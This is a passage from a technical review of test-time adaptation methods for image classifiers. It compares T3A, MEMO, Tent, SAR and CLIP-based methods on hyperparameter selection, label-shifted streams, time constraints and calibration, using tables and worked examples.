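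| Dataset and choice | Ordinary accuracy | Entropy | Information maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, learning rate | 9.70 | 20.49 | 1.49 |
| ImageNet-C, batch size | 5.61 | 42.31 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, number of steps | 0.30 | 1.94 | 1.25 |
| ImageNet-R, learning rate | 2.80 | 10.16 | 4.73 |
| ImageNet-R, batch size | 1.74 | 35.88 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R, number of steps | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

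Choosing settings by ordinary accuracy works much better than choosing them by entropy, but information maximisation is better still for two of the three choices on ImageNet-C. But on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, choosing the learning rate by information maximisation left accuracy 46.41 points below the best, compared with 1.14 points for ordinary accuracy.

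The 9.70-point error on ImageNet-C comes from very small learning rates, around 0.00001, whose results do not follow the line. This may be because such a low rate barely changes the model, so it stays accurate on ordinary photographs but improves little on corrupted ones. Cygert and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R show a similar weakness. When they chose EATA's settings by accuracy on ordinary photographs, the model gained 1.0 point, compared with 6.9 with oracle selection.

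T3A is another exception, because agreement is a poor guide to how well it has worked. After T3A, a straight line explains 80% of the variation in accuracy but only 46% of the variation in agreement. Kim and colleagues suggest that the features remain misaligned because T3A changes only the last layer. They did not test MEMO. The agreement approach also needs several models or runs and some ordinary images, although 5% of the original amount was enough for nearly the same precision.

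### Proposed rules for comparing methods

Rusak and colleagues propose choosing all important settings on ImageNet-C's four development corruptions, then using those settings unchanged on every other test set. They want new methods compared with simple baselines tuned the same way, and tested on the most robust models available, since users would want to improve those models.

They also say that researchers should tune the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice of parameters to update. The best choice of parameters depends on the network. On the development corruptions, their pseudo-labelling method gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 48.9 when it updated only the scales and shifts after batch normalisation, and 51.5 when it updated everything. For a vision transformer adapted with a different loss, updating everything gave 43.5 on the test corruptions, while updating only a small set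 of scales and shifts gave 51.8.

Cygert and colleagues add that papers should state how they chose their settings and should test methods on longer streams and on streams where similar images arrive together. They count only two earlier papers that chose settings without test labels, but this count omits T3A.

In *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that studies of medical image segmentation still differ in whether they let a method accumulate statistics across test images, and that some set-ups risk leaking labels. Their benchmark tests 20 methods with the same type of base network and the same input order, and without access to the original training data during adaptation.

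A ban on using test labels makes it harder to select settings by ordinary accuracy while the model is in use. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on held-out corruptions before deployment and supplying the model with them fixed.

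## How the base model and the mix of test images change the result

Even a method with well-chosen settings can help one model and harm another, or work on a shuffled test set and fail when the same images arrive grouped by class. TTAB makes these effects easier to see because Zhao and colleagues ran T3A and MEMO in one codebase under many conditions. The software covers 11 methods and five types of shift: corruptions, newly collected photographs, changes of style, changes in how common each class is, and misleading correlations. It includes batch and online adaptation, but Yu and colleagues note that it leaves out methods that process the whole test set first. Most of TTAB's results use oracle selection, which Cygert and colleagues call overoptimistic.

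### T3A and MEMO in TTAB

The table shows error rates in percent. MEMO resets the model after every batch here.

| Method and test set | No adaptation | Adapted | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A, OfficeHome | 39.2 | 35.7 | −3.5 |
| T3A, PACS | 39.5 | 31.0 | −8.5 |
| T3A, ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 83.1 | +0.7 |
| MEMO, CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | −2.0 |
| MEMO, CIFAR-10-C | about 44 | 38.1 | about −6 |

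The unadapted figure for CIFAR-10-C follows from the average over four datasets that Zhao and colleagues report.

On PACS, T3A removes 22% of the errors in TTAB's tests, compared with 6% in Iwasawa and Matsuo's tests on a ResNet-50 that kept batch normalisation. The base models probably explain much of the difference. Iwasawa and Matsuo trained on three of the four PACS styles, and their model had an error rate of 15.9% before adaptation. TTAB's published commands train the PACS model on the art pictures alone, so it makes many more mistakes for T3A to correct.

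A weak base model does not guarantee a large gain from T3A. On ImageNet-C, fewer than one in five pseudo-labels are correct before T3A filters the support set, compared with about three in five on PACS and OfficeHome. T3A seems to need a base model that makes many mistakes but is still right more than half the time.

Before adaptation, the error is almost the same on PACS and OfficeHome, but T3A reduces it more than twice as much on PACS. PACS has about 1,400 images per class and OfficeHome about 240, so T3A's entropy filter can be more selective on PACS. The seven PACS classes are also easier to tell apart than OfficeHome's 65 classes of household objects.

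MEMO, by contrast, helps on both CIFAR sets, but its average gain on PACS and OfficeHome is only about 0.8 points, and on PACS alone it barely changes the error. A sketch with slightly changed colours or angle is still a sketch, so if the network generally misclassifies sketches, its average prediction over the views will usually be wrong too.

### MEMO without resets

Zhao and colleagues found that unadapted models had an average error of 34.0% over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, OfficeHome and PACS. MEMO lowered this to 31.5% when they reset the model after each test image, but raised it to 66.6% when they let its updates carry over to later images.

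This fits preliminary experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which MEMO without resets came to predict one class for every input. Always predicting one class would give an error of 90% on the CIFAR sets and about 98% on OfficeHome, so the models in TTAB must have kept some accuracy, either early in each stream or on some datasets. How much accuracy they lost also depends on the learning rate, since a low enough rate would have left the models almost unchanged.

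Updating fewer parameters does not prevent collapse. TPT adjusts only CLIP's prompt, yet it also collapses without resets, and Huang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell further the longer they waited between resets.

### What the base model contributes

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality and properties of the base model. The most obvious factor is accuracy before adaptation, because pseudo-labels and entropy both depend on the model's predictions. But two models with similar accuracy can respond very differently to the same method.

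A method's gain on one model is a poor guide to its gain on another. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, Tent raised CLIP's accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 25.5% to 26.9%. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tent raised a ViT-Base's accuracy from 29.9% to 51.6%. Both models are vision transformers with layer normalisation, but they differ in their pretraining and in how they represent classes. The two studies also used different settings, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

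Models with the same architecture can differ widely in accuracy before adaptation. Deng and colleagues' unadapted ViT-Base was 55.5% accurate on ImageNet-C, nearly twice as accurate as Shamsi and colleagues' ViT-Base. The two papers probably used different pretrained weights. The gap between these unadapted models is larger than the gain from applying Tent to the weaker one.

Training with strong augmentation usually makes a model more accurate under shift, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it can reduce the gain from adaptation. The ImageNet-R results of Zhang and colleagues only partly support this. MEMO lowered the error of the standard ResNet-50 by 5.1 points, but that of the version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix by only 4.0. Tent lowered the error by nearly the same amount on both models, 6.2 and 6.3 points.

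MEMO may lose more because it makes its views with AugMix. A network already trained on AugMix images should give fairly consistent predictions for them, which leaves less disagreement for MEMO to use. With MEMO, the ResNet-50 trained with strong augmentation still had the lower final error, so accuracy after adaptation is a better basis for choosing a base model than the size of the gain.

The base model's type of normalisation also affects the result. With batch-normalisation adaptation, the images in a batch affect each other before the model learns anything from them. Group and layer normalisation treat each image separately, so an unusual batch cannot distort their statistics. This difference matters most when a batch contains mostly one class.

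### When one class fills the batch

Label shift means that the classes occur in different proportions from those in training. Researchers often simulate it by drawing the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. With $K$ classes, the average probability that two images drawn with the same proportions belong to the same class is

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+K\alpha}$$

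For ten classes, this is 10% when the classes are perfectly balanced, 18% at $\alpha=1$ and 92% at $\alpha=0.01$. At the lowest of these values, most batches consist almost entirely of one class. Zhao and colleagues report these errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs at $\alpha=0.01$:

| Method | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.8 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 77.8 |
| T3A | 15.9 |
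| MEMO | 0.1 |

The images in this test have no corruptions or unfamiliar styles, and the unadapted model already works well on them. With batch-normalisation adaptation, it gets more than three-quarters of them wrong.

For example, suppose one channel's output averages −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with a variance of 1 within each class. Training on equal numbers of both gives an overall mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so after normalisation a typical dog has the value $1/\sqrt{2}=0.71$ and a typical cat −0.71. A test batch containing only dogs has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Subtracting that mean gives the typical dog a value of 0, halfway between the two classes, and dogs with below-average outputs now have negative values, as the typical cat did in training. The layer has removed what the dogs have in common, which the classifier uses to tell them from cats.

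Mixing in the stored statistics limits the damage. With $N=16$ and a batch of 64, the batch still has a weight of 80%, and the typical dog comes out at 0.18. With $N=256$, the batch has a weight of 20%, and the typical dog comes out at 0.60, close to its normal value. But the higher $N$ would weaken the correction for a real corruption, so no single $N$ suits every stream.

T3A does not change these layers, and its accuracy falls more slowly. Suppose the stream starts with 1,000 dogs and the head misclassifies 78 of them, in line with the unadapted error of 7.8%. T3A adds those 78 features to the support sets of other classes. In a shuffled stream, each of those sets would also receive hundreds of correct images, but here they hold only their original weight vectors and misclassified dogs. Their prototypes therefore move towards the dog features, and T3A misclassifies more dogs. The entropy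 filter can't help much until better candidates arrive. T3A's error is still only about double that of the unadapted model, because most of the dogs go into the right set.

Such streams are common outside benchmarks. A camera on a car may see the same kind of road for minutes at a time. In *AR TTA*, Sojka (2023) tested existing methods on driving data and found that they did significantly worse than the unadapted model. Sojka also reports that these methods struggled to estimate batch-normalisation statistics when consecutive images were related or batches were small.

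### MEMO's error of 0.1%

As Zhang and colleagues designed it, MEMO could not have produced the last figure in the table. It adapts to one image, classifies it and resets, so its prediction for an image can't depend on which other images arrive around it. MEMO removed about a fifth of the mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 tests, but about 99% of them in TTAB's label-shift test.

The appendix to the TTAB paper offers an explanation. Zhao and colleagues changed MEMO to pool the gradients of all the images in a batch and make one shared update, so their version can learn from the other images in the batch. Their example configuration, written for Tent, uses batches of 64. At $\alpha=0.01$, nearly all the images in a batch show the same class.

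Adapting to a whole batch can correct mistakes that MEMO would reinforce if it adapted to each image separately. Suppose a network classifies 64 images of dogs as either "dog" or "cat", and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on 60 of them and 0.4 on the other four. For simplicity, assume that all views of an image get the same prediction. The marginal entropy gradient then pushes the "dog" score up by 0.198 for each of the 60 correct images and down by 0.097 for each of the four misclassified ones. If MEMO adapted to those four one at a time, it would make the network more confident that they were cats. But the average push over the whole batch is 0.179 in favour of "dog". If the shared update affects every image equally, all four are classified correctly once the gap between the two scores has moved by 0.41 towards "dog".

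Pooling helps here only because the batch contains one class. If the batch had equal numbers of cats and dogs, all classified with equal confidence, the pushes toward each class would cancel. With more updates, the network would eventually label every image a dog, which is normally a collapse but is correct for this batch. The reset then removes this bias before it can affect a batch of trucks.

Zhao and colleagues also used test labels to choose the number of update steps. On a mixed stream, this would favour stopping before one class dominates the predictions, but it can favour continuing on this stream. The published results do not separate the effects of pooling and label-based selection. Pooling must be essential, though, because choosing the number of steps cannot pass information from one image to another.

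A much simpler rule, assigning the most common predicted class in the batch to every image, should do about as well on such a stream. With an unadapted error of 7.8%, that class would almost always be right, and the rule would need no views or gradients.

The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10-C when related images arrive together. MEMO's error is 12.7% on that stream and 38.1% on shuffled images. The appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper contradicts their explanation that MEMO succeeds because it adapts to each image separately. A method that did so would make the same predictions in either order, apart from random differences in the views. Pooling would produce the 25.4-point improvement if neighbouring images mostly share a class.

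Using neighbouring images is legitimate if the system can wait for a batch, as in video, where the object in one frame is a good clue to the object in the next. But these two results shouldn't count as evidence for single-image adaptation. Rerunning both tests with one image per batch would settle the question, because MEMO's advantage on ordered streams should then disappear.

### Spurious correlations

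A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In training, about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group error, the highest error among the four combinations of bird and background, because average error can be low even when the model fails on waterbirds over land.

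T3A lowered the worst-group error from 29.1% to 22.3% in TTAB, one of its best results there. A plausible reason is that its new waterbird prototype averages over images with both water and land backgrounds, so it depends less on the background. If water counts as +1 and land as −1, the average background of waterbirds in training is 0.9. If the base model recognises 95% of the test waterbirds over water and 71% of those over land, the correctly labelled images in T3A's waterbird set have an average background of only 0.15. Landbirds over water that the model mistakes for waterbirds would raise this average somewhat.

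This works only because the base model already gets most of the difficult group right. ColoredMNIST, which TTAB also includes, is a harder test. The task is to classify handwritten digits, each in one of two colours, as below five or not. In the standard version, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour matches the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network that relies on colour alone is therefore wrong on 90% of the test images, while one that classified perfectly by shape alone would be wrong on 25%.

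If T3A starts with the colour-based network, it puts the red digits in one support set and the green ones in the other. Each prototype is then an average of digits of one colour, so the prototypes still separate the images by colour. Lowering entropy would make the same predictions more confident. The usual assumption of covariate shift also fails because the relation between colour and label has reversed, which unlabelled images can't reveal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no existing method handles all common types of shift, even when labels are used to choose its settings.

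### LAME, NOTE and SAR

Several methods try to make adaptation safer on ordered or mixed streams. For each batch, LAME, by Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), looks for new output probabilities that stay close to the network's predictions but are similar for images with similar features. It does so by repeating an update of this form until the values settle:

$$\tilde p_{ik}\;\propto\;p_{ik}\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde p_{jk}\Bigr)$$

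Here $p_{ik}$ is the network's probability of class $k$ for image $i$, $\tilde p_{ik}$ is the adjusted probability, and $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog, and two similar images, each with a weight of 0.5, have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One update raises the first image's probability of cat to 0.65, which changes the prediction from dog to cat.

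This correction makes sense when neighbouring images often share a class. On a shuffled stream, similar features are weaker evidence of a shared label, and LAME slightly lowered accuracy in Niu and colleagues' tests. Boudiaf and colleagues describe the method as deliberately conservative and report that, averaged over many scenarios, it is much more accurate than earlier methods and uses less time and memory. Because LAME never changes the model's parameters, a bad batch can't damage the model for later ones.

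NOTE, another 2022 method, addresses the two weaknesses of batch-based updates separately. Its normalisation layers use the stored statistics and correct them for a single image only if that image differs from them by more than chance would explain. NOTE also keeps a small memory of earlier images, with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class, and updates the model on this memory instead of the latest batch, so a long run of dogs cannot fill the data it learns from. However, the balance depends on pseudo-labels, and NOTE does not use the fact that, during such a run, the next image is probably another dog.

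SAR was designed for three difficult conditions: single images, classes that arrive one at a time, and mixed corruptions. It ignores any image whose entropy is above 40% of the maximum, then lowers the entropy of the rest with a two-part step. With parameters $\theta$ and average entropy $E$, SAR first moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla E(\theta+\epsilon)$$

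SAR then computes the gradient at that worse point but applies it to the original parameters. This favours flat regions of the entropy surface, so one noisy update is less likely to destabilise the model. It also restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls so low that the model has probably collapsed.

### Single-image and mixed streams in 2026

Shamsi and colleagues tested their own method alongside Tent, SAR and DeYO under SAR's three conditions. Their method keeps three copies of the normalisation parameters and lowers the entropy of each copy's predictions. A penalty discourages the copies from responding to the input in the same way, and the final prediction combines all three. All the methods carry their updates forward, even when they receive one image at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions. The ResNet-50 here uses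 group normalisation.

| Stream and base model | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | DeYO | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, ViT-Base | 29.9 | 51.6 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| One class at a time, ViT-Base | 29.9 | 53.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| One class at a time, ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 21.2 | 35.9 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Mixed corruptions, ViT-Base | 29.9 | 32.4 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Mixed corruptions, ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 34.4 |

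Neither the ResNet-50 nor the ViT-Base uses batch statistics, but Tent still lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than nine points when the classes arrive one at a time. Avoiding batch normalisation therefore removes one cause of failure, but the entropy update can still make adaptation fail. The choice of model matters at least as much, since Tent raises the ViT-Base's accuracy by 23 points on the same kind of stream.

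Tent's gain on the ViT-Base falls from 21.7 points on single images of one corruption to 2.4 on the mixture of corruptions, probably because an update that suits noise doesn't suit fog. SAR keeps its full gain, which is consistent with its design, although the experiment doesn't show whether the filter, the two-part step or the recovery rule is responsible.

The averages also obscure severe failures on particular types of corruption. When the test images arrive one class at a time, the ResNet-50 classifies 33.6% of foggy images correctly without adaptation, but only 1.0% with either Tent or DeYO. SAR gets 35.3%, and the three-copy method 15.8%. On snow, Tent lowers the ViT-Base's accuracy from 15.8% to 4.3%, while DeYO raises it to 64.3%.

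Shamsi and colleagues state that their method, which uses three copies of the model, beats the best baseline by about three points on mixed corruptions with the ResNet-50. Their table shows this lead over DeYO, but SAR beats their method by 3.8 points. With the ViT-Base, their method leads SAR by 3.6 points. Much of the method's advantage may come from using several copies. On single images with the ViT-Base, three copies without any penalty reached 62.2%, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.6 points that the full method gained over DeYO. Running three copies takes roughly three times as much computation as running one.

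The random seed can also affect the result. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO five times on single images with zoom blur, changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, although the final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 each time. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, so entropy would not have helped in choosing among the runs. Comparisons based on one run of each method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

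CLIP is less fragile. Huang and colleagues tested several online methods on streams with increasingly uneven classes, up to one in which each class arrives separately. None collapsed, but most stayed close to the unadapted model's accuracy and got slightly worse as the stream became more uneven. Two other methods, StatA and MOON, predict the labels of a whole batch together and account for how common each class appears to be. Both improved as the classes became more uneven, and when each class arrived separately, StatA reached 53.5% and MOON 71.0%.

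## Delay and overconfidence, which accuracy figures leave out

Most tests of adaptation don't supply the next images until the method has finished with the current ones. A method that takes a second per image can therefore score as well as one that takes a hundredth of a second, even though a real camera would keep producing images in the meantime. Accuracy also leaves out the probability a model assigns to its answer, so it doesn't measure how well that probability still predicts whether the answer is right.

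### Tests in which the images do not wait

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, proposed a test in which batches arrive at a constant rate, normally as fast as the unadapted model can process them. If a method takes $\delta$ milliseconds per batch and a new batch arrives every $\gamma$ milliseconds, the method adapts to only one batch in every

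$$C=\left\lceil \delta/\gamma\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A second copy of the model labels the batches in between. For methods that carry their updates forward, such as Tent, this copy has the latest updates. For MEMO it is the unadapted model.

An earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, gives these error rates for a ResNet-50 on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions.

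| Method | Error, images wait (%) | Error, constant stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |

MEMO loses nearly all of its 5.7-point gain because the unadapted model labels almost every image. Tent adapts to about a third of the batches but keeps most of its gain, because its updates also help on the rest.

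SHOT does slightly better when it misses batches, and the effect is much larger on ImageNet-R. There, its error is 70.3% when the stream pauses for it to adapt, which is worse than the unadapted model's 63.8%, but 62.6% when images arrive at a constant rate and it misses some batches. Missing batches probably helps by limiting over-adaptation. If so, a lower learning rate might do the same, and being slow is not an advantage in itself.

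The second copy of the model makes this test fairly lenient. When Alfarra and colleagues allowed only one model and replaced each missed prediction with a random guess, error rates rose to 85.3% for EATA, 87.0% for Tent and 89.7% for SHOT, all worse than with no adaptation. Batch-normalisation adaptation, which adds almost no delay, stayed at 66.7%.

### Tempora's three measures

Sreeram and colleagues object that a stream tied to the model's own speed can't represent an outside requirement such as a camera's frame rate. Rounding up also hides real differences in speed. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, methods that take 101 and 200 milliseconds both miss half of them. Their framework, Tempora, sets its limits in milliseconds and uses one model, with a buffer that holds the newest batch until another replaces it. It has three measures:

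- **Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the model loses any that it can't start in time. The score is the share of batches it answers multiplied by its accuracy on them.
- **Value that decays with delay.** The user sends a new batch as soon as the last answer arrives, so the model misses nothing, but late answers count for less.
- **A fixed time budget.** The method can spend a set amount of extra time on adaptation over the whole stream. When that runs out, the model stops changing and labels the remaining images as it is.

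For the second measure, each batch's accuracy is multiplied by

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the normal processing time, $d$ is the delay beyond it, and $T$ is the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. Tent answers a batch in 41 milliseconds but then takes another 56 to update, so the next answer takes 97. With $\lambda=39.9$ and $T=50$ milliseconds, $d$ is about 57 milliseconds and Tent keeps only 15% of its accuracy.

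The researchers tested nine methods with a ResNet-50 on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, each under 16 time limits, for a total of 240 timed tests. CMF, a 2024 method that smooths the model's parameters over time, was the most accurate on ten of the 15 corruptions without a time limit. In the timed tests, another method beat it 211 times, and it did worse than no adaptation 79 times. ETA, a version of EATA that needs no training data, was the most accurate in 103 timed tests but on none of the corruptions without a limit.

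CMF loses on a third of the corruptions even with unlimited time, a rate that would give 80 losses out of 240. The rest of the 211 losses depend on how many strict time limits the researchers included. Under hard deadlines, the average rank correlation with the untimed results was −0.19 when batches arrived every 40 milliseconds, but 0.97 when they arrived every 160. The usual rankings are therefore reliable for slow streams, at least for these methods and this hardware.

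The next table gives the scores under the strictest limit of each kind, averaged over the corruptions. NEO re-centres the features without a gradient step.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Hard deadlines (%) | Decaying value (%) | Fixed budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 41.1 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
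| Tent | 97.1 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

With hard deadlines, ETA is right on 45.6% of the images it classifies, but it classifies only 41% of the batches. To match batch-normalisation adaptation, it would need to be right on 75.1% of those images.

The scores below 1% in the last column have a different cause. After the budget ran out, Tent, ETA and CMF got 0.1% of the remaining images right, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics built up from too few batches. SHOT-IM, a form of SHOT without pseudo-labels, keeps the statistics from training, and its accuracy did not collapse. A different way of freezing the model might avoid the near-zero scores, so they are weak evidence against brief adaptation in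 general.

### What MEMO and T3A cost

Tempora leaves out MEMO, saying that its gains are unlikely to make up for its delay. The running times that Zhang and colleagues published for a ResNet-50 allow a rough check of this claim.

| Method | Seconds per image, 4 views | Seconds per image, 64 views |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation averaging | 0.063 | 0.774 |
| MEMO | 0.104 | 0.975 |

Most of the time at 64 views goes into making and classifying the views. The update adds only about a fifth of the total.

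Suppose an image arrives every 0.1 seconds and the model loses an image if a newer one replaces it first. A method that answers a fraction $a$ of the images with accuracy $A$ gets $aA$ of the whole stream right. To beat an unadapted model with accuracy $A_0$, which is fast enough to answer everything, it needs

$$A>\frac{A_0}{a}$$

The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is 46.8% accurate on ImageNet-R. With four views, MEMO takes 0.1037 seconds per image and classifies 96.4% of the images in time, so it needs about 48.5% accuracy on those images to match 46.8% overall. With 64 views, it classifies only 10.3% in time and can't match the 46.8%, because it would need 456% accuracy on those images.

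MEMO's actual accuracy with 64 views is 50.8%, a four-point gain. Four views would have to preserve a little over two-fifths of that gain. This seems possible, since Zhang and colleagues report significant gains from as few as four or eight views, but they show the errors only in a graph. Augmentation averaging with four views takes 0.063 seconds and misses nothing, so any gain would count in full.

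The result depends heavily on what happens to missed images. Under Alfarra and colleagues' rounding rule with a single model, 0.1037 seconds counts as two intervals, so MEMO with four views would miss half the images and need 93.6% accuracy. If a second, unadapted model labels the missed images, MEMO can hardly do worse than that model alone. With 64 views, it adapts to one image in ten and raises overall accuracy by about 0.4 points.

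These timings come from a TITAN RTX, a graphics card released in 2018, and from code that made the views one after another. Zhang and colleagues expect making them in parallel to be much faster. With 64 views, MEMO would have to run about nine times faster to break even in this example.

T3A has no comparable problem. It needs one extra pass through the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes accounts for about 2 million of the network's 4 billion multiplications. It also has to maintain its support sets. Jang and colleagues measured adaptation times with a ResNet-18:

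| Method | VLCS (s) | PACS (s) | OfficeHome (s) | TerraIncognita (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 0.62 | 0.58 | 3.44 | 1.61 |
| Tent | 53.32 | 15.17 | 50.56 | 76.48 |
| SHOT | 55.10 | 20.97 | 54.66 | 77.08 |

T3A's times are so short that they probably leave out the pass through the feature extractor, which would exaggerate its advantage. T3A takes longest on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, so the time spent maintaining the support sets may be more noticeable on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

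Zhang and colleagues also suggest saving time with MEMO by adapting only when the model's confidence is below some threshold. This requires a model whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Why adaptation makes models overconfident

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

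$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and gives 40 images a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and matches it in the second, so the calibration error, averaged over all 100 images, is 6%.

Lowering entropy usually gives the leading class more probability, whether or not that class is right. If a model predicts (0.7, 0.3) on a set of images and is right on 70% of them, it is well calibrated on that set. If adaptation then changes every prediction to (0.85, 0.15), accuracy stays at 70% but the calibration gap grows from zero to 15 points.

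*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in CLIP on ImageNet-A. The analysis included only images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation, so accuracy could not change either.

| Method | Share of images with the same answer (%) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9 | +12.9 | +10.5 |
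| TDA | 89.9 | +8.8 | +8.6 |
| TPS | 65.9 | +29.7 | +20.3 |

TDA does not minimise entropy, so entropy minimisation can't be the only cause of overconfidence. TDA's cache adds a bonus to some classes' scores, and wider differences between scores also make predictions more confident.

TPT adapts to the average prediction across its most confident views but makes its final prediction from the original image. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a source of poor calibration. A clear crop may justify high confidence when the full image does not.

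Overconfidence also affects methods that carry their updates forward. When Tent adapted to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, its calibration error kept rising during the stream until it had tripled, according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent lowered the error rate on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised calibration error from 5.3% to 12.6%. REM, the paper's own method, had an error rate of 39.2% and a calibration error of 8.7%, so larger gains in accuracy need not bring worse calibration. *COME* (2024) lowers entropy more cautiously, on the grounds that a model should not become extremely confident about every test image.

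### CLIP methods compared under one setup

*The Illusion of Progress* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 adaptation methods for CLIP on 15 datasets. Every method started with the phrase "a photo of a", and all the single-image methods used the same 64 views. The table shows results for CLIP with a ResNet-50. ZERO has no calibration error listed because it outputs only a vote.

| Method | Average accuracy, four shifted sets (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet-V2 (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet-A (%) | Calibration error, ImageNet-R (%) |
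|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.70 | 2.98 | 21.28 | 0.98 |
| TPT | 43.83 | 13.89 | 31.12 | 10.56 |
| MTA | 43.89 | 17.79 | 42.68 | 14.88 |
| ZERO | 44.24 | – | – | – |
| TPS | 43.80 | 32.95 | 56.69 | 29.28 |
| TDA | 42.24 | 10.69 | 29.07 | 0.88 |

TPT dates from 2022, and the best later single-image method, ZERO, beats it by only 0.4 points. TPS, which led the TTABC comparison using richer class descriptions, is no better than TPT here and slightly worse than ZERO. This supports the suspicion that much of its lead in TTABC came from the descriptions rather than its update.

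TPT and TPS are almost equally accurate, but TPS's calibration error is more than twice TPT's on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, TPS is right 28% of the time, and if it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 85%.

The claim that progress since TPT has been marginal is less convincing for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. On the four shifted sets, TPT raises SigLIP's average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%, while ZERO reaches 72.4% and TPS 72.2%. On ImageNet-A, ZERO leads TPT by 15 points. On ten datasets that are more specialised, however, TPT is the only one of the seven single-image methods tested to improve on unadapted SigLIP, by just 0.2 points.

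Adaptation also helps less if training has already tuned the model. On the specialised datasets, TPT adds 2.0 points of accuracy to ordinary CLIP but 0.9 to a version whose prompt was learned from labelled ImageNet images. Of the six single-image methods tested on a version trained to resist attacks, five reduce accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points and one, C-TPT, improves it.

Sheng and colleagues also tested whether low confidence can still be used to detect images from unknown classes. They removed half the classes from the list of possible answers and measured how often the model was more confident on an image from a remaining class than on one from a removed class. This happened 66.2% of the time for unadapted CLIP, and the single-image methods lowered that figure by 0.6 to 4.1 points.

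On images altered by an attacker, unadapted CLIP with a vision transformer gets 1.8% right and TPT gets 1.9%, but ZERO gets 37.7% and R-TPT 37.6%. Combining many views seems to disrupt the attack, while TPT still bases its prediction on the altered image. These attacks were designed against unadapted CLIP, so attacks designed against ZERO might succeed more often.

Methods that store features also risk letting altered images into their memory. Mixing such images into the stream lowered TDA's average accuracy from 58.1% to 56.5%, and on satellite images it removed TDA's entire gain. T3A's support sets could be vulnerable in the same way.

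### Repairing confidence after adaptation

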